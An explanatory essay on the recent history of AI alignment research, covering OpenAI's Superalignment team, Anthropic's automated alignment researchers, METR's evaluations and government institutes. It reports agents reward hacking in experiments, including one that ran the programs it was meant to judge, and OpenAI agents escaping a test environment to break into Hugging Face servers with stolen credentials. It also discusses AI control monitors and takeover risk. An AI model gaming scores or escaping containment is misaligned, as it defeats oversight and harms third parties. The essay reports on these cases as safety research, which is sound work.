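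The promise was so vague that it is hard to say when OpenAI broke it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 5 per cent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a brief second-hand summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem rather than to this team, and it expected other teams to contribute. It ended the team after ten months and did not answer Kahn's questions. The most generous reading gives OpenAI until July 2027 to keep its promise, but assumes a large later increase that none of Kahn's sources had heard of.

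Most sources said the shortage of computing power grew worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal. He said he regretted it, left the board and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. One source disagreed and traced the shortage to the team's earliest days.

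All of them spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it, though Altman said he had not known about that clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. The shortage is therefore well supported, but the exact percentage is not. The commitment seems to have depended heavily on one executive's standing, and it did not last after he fell from favour.

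### The team breaks up

Sutskever left in mid-May 2024. Leike posted "I resigned" on 15 May and explained why two days later, in posts quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to do this research, but that he had long disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities. OpenAI told the remaining 25 or so members that it was ending the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

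Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work". Kahn summarized their approach as one that would put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about future ones. Their response was a disagreement about research as well as a defence of the company, since DeepMind's safety team later moved in a similar direction.

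By the end of May, Leike had joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission". His new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research. Lazzaro noted in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (2024) that the job sounded almost identical to his old one.

Others followed him out of OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August. He said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

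Kokotajlo's figure is one former employee's estimate, and it excludes people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. He also said that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, so the research may not have fallen by half. But the weak-to-strong paper had twelve authors, and at least five of them had left OpenAI within nine months of its publication: Leike, Sutskever, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeff Wu.

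The coauthors now work at several organizations. Leike and Kirchner have continued to publish together at Anthropic, where Wu has worked on interpretability. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that plans to build superintelligence before selling anything else. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. Adrien Ecoffet was still at OpenAI in July 2026, when the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西, 2026) named him among the researchers who also took part in OpenAI's policy work. Anthropic gained the team's leader and several experienced people, but some of the expertise stayed at OpenAI.

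### Automated alignment research at Anthropic

In April 2026, Leike's group reported its first large test of the automated researcher that he and Sutskever had proposed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on the problem that Burns and colleagues posed in 2023. Its other authors included Leike, Kirchner and Joe Benton, who has since moved to METR.

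The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum for their findings and a server that scored their attempts. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of task on which recovery had been poor in 2023. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents reached 97 per cent after another five days, with 800 hours of work between them, at a cost of about $18,000.

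One of their methods treats the teacher as a witness who is more reliable on some questions than on others. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(y | w) ∝ P(w | y) · P(y)

Here y is a possible correct answer and w is the teacher's label. P(y) comes from the strong model's predictions before this training. P(w | y) is the chance that the teacher would give that label if y were correct, which the method estimates from clues such as the teacher's confidence. When the teacher seems unreliable, P(y) counts for more. The student trains on the resulting labels, and the method then uses the improved student to recalculate them. The method recovered 78 per cent of the gap.

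The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so a high score might partly reflect a good fit to that one test. Results on other tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding. The second method recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made the results worse in coding. When the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training systems, it improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had scored 78 per cent. The method that scored 97 per cent has apparently not been tested this way.

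The agents also cheated. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In coding, one ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read off the results. The researchers found these tricks and disqualified the entries. Reward hacking, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems" ten years earlier, now affected the agents that were supposed to help solve such problems.

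Wen and colleagues deliberately chose a problem with a single numerical score. They think the main obstacle in alignment research is becoming the design of evaluations that agents can't game, rather than coming up with ideas and testing them. Anthropic adds in its summary that problems in alignment research are often much harder to score than those in capabilities research. This is concerning because agents that are good at raising a score may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research.

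### Ten measurable failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, training for about half an hour per attempt. A separate copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that used test data or imitated a stronger model. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

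A score of 100 per cent would mean a perfect result on every test the agents were trying to improve, and zero would mean no progress on at least one of them.

| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it apparently knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
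| Jailbreaks | Gives in to disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

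The best methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the methods with 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, averaged over several runs, compared with 20 per cent for the human ideas. But the agents' figure reflects the best of more than 150 attempts in a run, whereas the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. According to Anthropic, the agents' lead over the best human idea was much smaller, at 20 per cent. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

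A final experiment came closer to the original plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released, and its winning method used about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. That comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the usual procedure also has to deal with many problems outside the ten on the list, including rare ones that nobody has a test for.

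The researchers checked 1,601 of the agents' records and found attempts to cheat in 39. Most of these attempts were visible in the agents' written reasoning, which may not be true of later models.

Leike and Sutskever's deadline is now about seven months away. Automated researchers work well on failures that people already know how to measure, and that part of the agenda has done better than many expected in 2023. The harder part was supervising systems whose work nobody can score. Stanciuc reported that Evan Hubinger admitted in September that there was still no plan for aligning superintelligence. That admission applies to Anthropic, where Leike now works.

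### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

In September 2024, Altman announced OpenAI's next team with "alignment" in its name, Mission Alignment, led by safety researcher Joshua Achiam. Its job was different from Superalignment's. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI called it "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission and the effects of AI. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed the team and moved its seven employees to other teams. OpenAI probably lost little technical research in this closure, unlike when it disbanded Superalignment.

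Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist, to study how AI would change society. He had joined the company as an intern in 2017. The following year, Zhidongxi reports, he warned Elon Musk that racing to build artificial general intelligence would sacrifice safety. Musk called him a jackass, and Achiam's colleagues later gave him a golden donkey trophy. He left in July 2026, after less than six months as chief futurist. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, now runs OpenAI's Strategic Futures team.

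Three more people who had worked on safety or ethics left OpenAI at around the same time: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). But the company was losing senior people in many jobs, including the heads of applications and enterprise sales (Fortune, 2026), so the departures alone are not evidence of a new dispute over safety.

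OpenAI still does a good deal of safety work. Entries from October and November 2026 on its *Safety* page include an updated Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Another October entry describes how OpenAI detects misalignment in its most advanced models. Others cover protections for teenagers and the use of its models for covert operations. These entries fit the emphasis on present models that Altman and Brockman described in 2024. None of the recent entries announces anything like the four-year programme to align superintelligence, though a news page is not a complete record of a company's research.

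A dispute in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely OpenAI's safety staff can work with outsiders. On October 1, OpenAI said that three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had parted ways with them (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Korbak and Balesni were listed first and second on the best-known paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought.

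The dismissals followed a serious incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had objected to how he did it without giving him details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In their open letter, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

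They addressed the letter to three bodies that advise OpenAI or oversee its safety work, including its Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They worried that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. OpenAI answered that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

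Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigation. OpenAI did not specify in its statement what the three had shared or how it had caused harm, so outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair. In either case, safety researchers who are unsure what they may tell outside evaluators will probably share less with them.

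## Independent evaluators and government institutes

Two former OpenAI researchers, Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, started METR. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021 for theoretical work on alignment, and he also set up a group there to test other organisations' models. Barnes built that group into METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a separate non-profit. Christiano then went to work for the US government, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for Britain's AI Security Institute, and in 2026 he co-founded Resolution, which was first called Sequent.

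An outside evaluator can test several companies' models in the same way and publish results a company dislikes. A government institute can also draw on classified information about weapons and advise ministers who might distrust a company's account of its own product. But most of this work requires access to the models, which the companies largely control.

### How METR measures what AI can do

METR is best known for a graph of the length of tasks that AI systems can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure it uses, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for a task that a model completes on half its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

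1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean, to get the task's length, t. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses an estimate.
2. A model attempts each task six times, with tools that METR provides. Software and staff look for reward hacking, and reviewers rescore attempts that cheated.
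3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

In its simplest form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β were 1, the model would succeed on 20 per cent of attempts at tasks four times as long as its horizon.

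The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI system can work alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human testers also came to each task without background, as a new contractor would, so someone who already knew the project would need less time. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third.

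| Model | Added to METR's list | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The figures in the table imply a doubling time of less than four months, although METR enlarged its set of tasks in between.

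METR now has trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. Its new set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those 31 (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but it still convinced her that her January forecast was much too cautious. In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

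METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders have been able to check its results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human timings and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. Growth in the horizons is also harder to interpret than a straight line on the graph suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

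METR updated its measurements on 20 November in a report Barnes co-wrote. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined abilities that could speed up AI research. The update added much longer tasks and some with no clear right answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

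The time horizon is therefore most informative about work that a computer can check, which is also the work that companies can most easily train models to do. Despite this limit, METR's list provides a comparison that a company testing only its own models could not have produced. It includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and several Chinese developers.

### METR inside Anthropic

AI companies use stronger models internally before they release them, so evaluators need to see more than the public ones. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators employee-level access, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, with its equipment and internal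 tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic wants to be accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious users or competitors. The arrangement therefore lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. The company says evaluators should own none of its shares and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

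The first big result came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

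Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's findings. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster, which is a sensible reason on both safety and commercial grounds. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely state its main conclusions about risk. But METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust its judgment on the most important points.

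Before the assessment appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic could take away any powers it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would generally bar someone from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

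The objection about powers is correct, and Amodei's comparison with banks obscures this, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The objection about closeness is harder to judge from METR's conduct so far. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's public statement that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. An evaluator afraid of the company would probably not have said so publicly. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and a finding that its research was speeding up may have appealed to investors as much as it alarmed everyone else. Advising the company to stop a training run would be a better test of METR's independence.

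Besides its Anthropic work, METR has tested the systems that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and investigated the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Testing models for the US government

Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in April 2024. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, mainly for abilities relevant to national security, and to advise on how to reduce the risks. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Christiano stayed on as a senior adviser under the next administration.

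Governments have an advantage in this kind of testing because judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires knowing which steps are difficult, and much of that knowledge is secret. The US centre has also tested models whose developers had no reason to invite testing. In September 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. An American agency has an obvious interest in such a result, but DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so researchers elsewhere can repeat the test.

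### The UK institute and the Alignment Project

Irving joined the UK AI Security Institute as a research director and later became its chief scientist. At first he worked mostly on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end he spent about 80 per cent of his time advising other research teams and policymakers.

In his 2026 farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, Irving explained that the institute's work depends on how far a risk has developed. Companies already have safeguards against people seeking help with biological weapons, so the institute can try to break those safeguards. When it started to study AI control, which means using a model safely even if it may be working against its developers, no company had defences to attack, so the institute's researchers had to build imitations and attack those. OpenAI and Anthropic have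 since introduced monitors as defences of this kind, though the monitors review an agent's actions after the fact.

Irving also found that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. He told 80,000 Hours that officials abroad took METR's research more seriously when the institute presented it together with its own. A few days after he arrived, colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. A company researcher might well have been consulted too, but would have had a stake in the outcome.

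The institute's clearest attempt to widen the field is its £30 million Alignment Project, which funds research outside the AI companies in subjects such as complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. Grants are typically between £50,000 and £1 million, and some researchers also get computing power and expert advice. A company could fund the same work, but it would have less reason to support research that might show its own methods to be inadequate.

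One company, OpenAI, did contribute to the fund. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund's total of just over £27 million at the time. OpenAI said the grant would not affect how the institute chose projects and would support more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed.

OpenAI also said that companies are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a great deal of computing power, and that they learn what works by releasing models gradually. It conceded that they have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. It wanted outsiders to work on ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stop working as models improve.

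### Irving's change of mind

When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, where researchers have better access to the strongest models. In his farewell post, he called this belief "a bad take" and blamed it partly on having worked at such companies for so long.

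Irving still thinks some research is easiest inside a company, such as work that requires reinforcement learning at full scale. But people who do that research easily come to see it as the only important kind. Together with shared tastes and "a dose of groupthink", this keeps safety work at the companies to a narrow range of strategies. He told Tom Reed in an interview for 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers at the companies should leave for governments or non-profits, though not all at once. He reasoned that the companies already have many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than elsewhere, and colleagues would partly cover for anyone who left.

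Irving described the leading companies' plan as training models to have good character, having them help supervise one another, and monitoring them closely. He said this could work, but he doubts that methods that succeed on present models will keep succeeding once models outperform the people who supervise them. He and Amodei had argued about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on enough good behaviour would continue to behave well as it grew. Irving was less confident, and a later experience at DeepMind reinforced his view. His team had trained the chatbot Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist, but when they also taught it to write poetry, it would write racist poems.

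Sparrow was a weak model by today's standards, and Reed objected that better models generalise better. Irving partly agreed. His stronger argument is that trial and error can improve capabilities further than alignment, because mistakes in the two have different consequences. If each new generation of superhuman models had a 20 per cent chance of failing in either respect, developers would notice when a model was too incapable to be useful and try again, but they might not get another chance after training a capable model with bad aims.

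Beth Barnes found one known problem in experiments she ran at OpenAI, where Irving had hired her. Pairs of people debated the answer to a physics question in front of a judge who did not know it. Barnes found several ways for the dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent all but one. The dishonest debater could still give a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater could locate. The honest debater might suspect a flaw but could not show it to the judge, who therefore had no reason to doubt the argument. Irving thinks every form of scalable oversight may run into this problem with superhuman models, and he knows of no good solution.

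### Resolution's case for a new organisation

Resolution combines researchers from the UK institute's alignment team with Timaeus, a non-profit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to initially raise $100 million to $150 million, much of it for computing. Resolution argues in its founding statement that safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. It wants several research groups to pursue different approaches, all of which could fail. It hopes that one success would give stronger grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system.

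Its list of subjects includes agent foundations, the kind of theory MIRI worked on before the first experimental teams existed. Irving wants theory to identify where a training method will break, small experiments to test the prediction, and companies to try the methods that survive. He thinks companies neglect theory because trying things out has worked in machine learning for decades, and he accepts that they may be right to continue.

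The founders considered joining a company, which would have given them models, security and a view of how training works in practice. They decided against it partly because urgent problems with current products tend to crowd out other research at companies. They also wrote that "we might need to yell", since bad news about alignment is easier to publicise from outside. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed this in *Import AI 461*, where he wrote that outside groups improve the chances of finding better methods while remaining free to raise the alarm about the leading companies. He was less worried than Irving about current models, because he thinks the industry has learned to observe and correct their failures, but he agreed that self-improving AI will need better techniques.

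Resolution's plan depends heavily on automation. A computer can check a proof, so the founders expect AI to speed up theory more reliably than experiments whose results are open to interpretation. But choosing which theorems are worth proving takes what the founders call tacit knowledge, which they say models do not yet have to the same degree as the best researchers. METR's November results support this, since the models could not design a single useful evaluation. Resolution will therefore need many experienced people even if its automation goes well.

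Resolution's founders say a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is now one of the obstacles to spending the money available for alignment. They admit that they may make the shortage worse by hiring from the same small group. They do not plan to train people who still need a lot of mentoring, and they acknowledge that this could leave fewer openings for newcomers. The early teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, by contrast, taught newcomers on the job. If every new organisation recruits only experienced people, the field will eventually run short of them.

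### What the founders now expect

Christiano (2026) announced his new role on 9 September in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. If no such loss occurs in the first year, those figures imply a risk of about 6 per cent in each of the next two. He said he gave the figures to convey how big he thinks the problem is, and that they were not based on a precise model.

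Christiano expects AI could take over AI research within several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers. If that effect is strong enough to overcome limits on computing power, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the past nine years. Companies use reinforcement learning to train their agents to get as much reward as possible. He had long thought this might lead AI systems to seek power and hide what they were doing, and he believes recent incidents show the danger is real. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

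One of METR's two November reports, its assessment of Anthropic, makes a rapid acceleration look more likely, because METR found nothing that would obviously stop it. The weak results on judgment in the other report suggest that full automation of research may take longer than progress in coding implies. Irving expects this gap to close quickly as companies collect data on work that is harder to check, and he thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years. He conceded to Reed that it could take ten, and wished that someone would track how fast models were improving at hard-to-check work, which METR's new tasks have started to do.

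Irving also rejected an argument that Reed attributed to Rohin Shah. According to this argument, models trained only on tasks that last a week or a month will not learn to take over the world, because that would take much longer. Irving answered that a plan lasting years can consist of steps that each take less than a week. A model that can write such a plan and correct its mistakes may not need to have practised the whole plan.

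Irving said the world should slow down AI development "now", and that a careful analysis would probably put the right moment in the past. He thinks one company would find it hard to slow down alone, but that agreement among fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and national leaders, might be enough. Christiano also wants governments to coordinate, but puts more emphasis on what companies can do by themselves, including slowing down when necessary.

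Neither Irving nor Christiano has renounced the decision to study real machine-learning systems. Irving still plans experiments, and Christiano spent two years testing commercial models. But both led the work that made human feedback practical for language models, and neither now believes that the methods descended from it are enough for superintelligence. Christiano said from the beginning that the simple version of RLHF would not be enough, so his forecast reflects a judgment that the later, harder work has not kept up, more than a change of mind.

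### Independence and overlapping roles

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards. He was previously a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. His new post resembles the one Open Philanthropy obtained for Holden Karnofsky in 2017, except that Christiano has done the kind of technical work he will oversee.

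He remains an adviser to the US government's testing centre. To avoid a conflict of interest, he takes no part in anything that concerns OpenAI or in the evaluation of any company's models. The wider ban makes sense, because an OpenAI board member could also help OpenAI by being strict with its competitors. But NIST hired him to design and run those evaluations, so the government has lost his help with the work he was best qualified to do. He also still knows what he learned about other companies' models before the recusal.

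| Organisation | Ties to AI companies | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Five companies have supplied access to models or free use of them; some staff have close friends at AI companies | Publishes its ties and says when a company has redacted its findings |
| UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI gave about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money | OpenAI has no say in which projects get grants |
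| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | An adviser sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board | He takes no part in model evaluations |
| Resolution | May need companies' unreleased models | Stays outside the companies and plans to publish openly |

People move between evaluators and AI companies in both directions. Joe Benton went from Anthropic's safety team to METR, and the original time-horizon paper lists a co-author who had already left METR for Anthropic. Evaluators benefit from staff who know how a laboratory works, and could hardly find enough of them elsewhere. But staff who hope to work for a company later may evaluate it too leniently. Recusals do not help, because the conflict comes from a job the person does not have yet. A ban on such moves for a year or two would help, but it would also make evaluators less attractive to the few people who have the skills.

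Governments also have trouble keeping senior staff. Irving said the UK institute hires talented junior researchers much more easily than experienced ones, and he and part of its alignment team have now left for Resolution. Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist, left for family reasons and will continue to advise it. In his farewell post, he asked experienced research directors to apply for his job.

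## Whether people, institutions or results mattered most

The early teams often got a method, trained researchers and a new organisation out of the same project. Anyone who gives most of the credit to the people and their organisations is relying on three premises:

1. Other researchers would soon have reached the main technical results.
2. The trained people, and the teams they formed, would not have existed without the early groups.
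3. Those people changed later safety work for the better.

The argument depends on people, institutions and results together. RLHF itself deserves much of the credit if nobody else would have developed it for a decade. The early groups deserve little if equally good people would have turned up anyway. If the people mainly helped companies build AI faster, they mattered a great deal but did harm.

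The premises also partly conflict. The best reason to think someone else would have developed RLHF is that machine learning had many able researchers, but those researchers might also have become the leaders of the safety field. The premises are compatible only if many people could have done the work but few of them would have chosen safety. In a comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano attributed his disagreement with Habryka to a general difference in outlook. He tends to think underlying conditions determine what happens, while Habryka sees more room for chance. Christiano's outlook is also a reason to be cautious about crediting particular people, including those he trained.

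### Would the results have come anyway?

Other researchers would probably have developed the best-known methods anyway. Florian Böhm's group trained a summariser on human ratings in 2019 without help from OpenAI, and Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published sparse autoencoders for language models a few weeks before Anthropic did.

Christiano maintains that somebody was always going to do RLHF. Habryka wrote that he remembered defenders of the research telling him, in earlier debates, that it would probably not happen without them. If his memory is right, some of them began to call RLHF inevitable only after it had become controversial, though it may still have been inevitable.

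Whole research programmes are harder to separate from the people who ran them. It was unusual to spend several years tracing the connections between individual neurons, and when Olah left OpenAI, the colleagues who knew how to do it mostly stopped. Even the sparse autoencoder papers that appeared at nearly the same time were probably not fully independent, because Olah's group had already interested other people in solving superposition.

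An early result can also save other people work. Christiano points out in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that much of the older alignment research was necessary only if learning from human feedback took an impractical number of judgments. The 2017 experiments were valuable for testing this, even if the method would inevitably have been developed anyway.

### What carried on when people left

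Departures provide a rough test of whether the written results were enough for an organisation to continue the work without the researchers who produced them.

| Who left | Method | Research programme | Team | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Olah, from Google Brain (2016–2018) | Published work stayed in use | No group took up the 2016 list | Never formed | None |
| Irving and Christiano, from OpenAI's human feedback team (by early 2021) | Went into OpenAI's products | Continued under Leike | Mostly stayed | None |
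| Olah, from OpenAI (end of 2020) | Hardly used there for two years | Stopped there, continued at Anthropic | Turned to other work | None |
| Leike, from DeepMind (2021) | Became standard in the industry | Shifted towards debate | Continued and grew | None |
| Leike and Sutskever, from OpenAI (2024) | Code stayed public | Continued at Anthropic | OpenAI closed it | OpenAI had already fallen far short on computing power |
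| Nobody: Anthropic's founders stayed (2026) | – | Continued | Grew | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone |

The methods survived every departure, though one went almost unused for two years. Both commitments failed while the people who had made them were still at the company, so keeping those people was not enough to protect the commitments.

A method lasts because other people can easily copy it once someone has written it down. Its survival is little evidence of how long it would have taken someone else to develop it, so we shouldn't conclude from this that the methods mattered most.

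Human feedback and interpretability contrast most sharply, though both lost their leaders at OpenAI within weeks of each other. Tacit knowledge does not explain the difference, since the interpretability researchers Cammarata and Goh stayed at OpenAI, while the human feedback team had lost both Irving and Christiano.

When Christiano left OpenAI, Leike arrived to take over the work on human feedback, and Ryan Lowe's group was already turning the method into a product. Progress was also easy to judge by whether raters preferred the new model's answers. Interpretability at OpenAI had no new leader, no product that depended on it and no agreed measure of success. At Anthropic, a co-founder of the company led the interpretability work.

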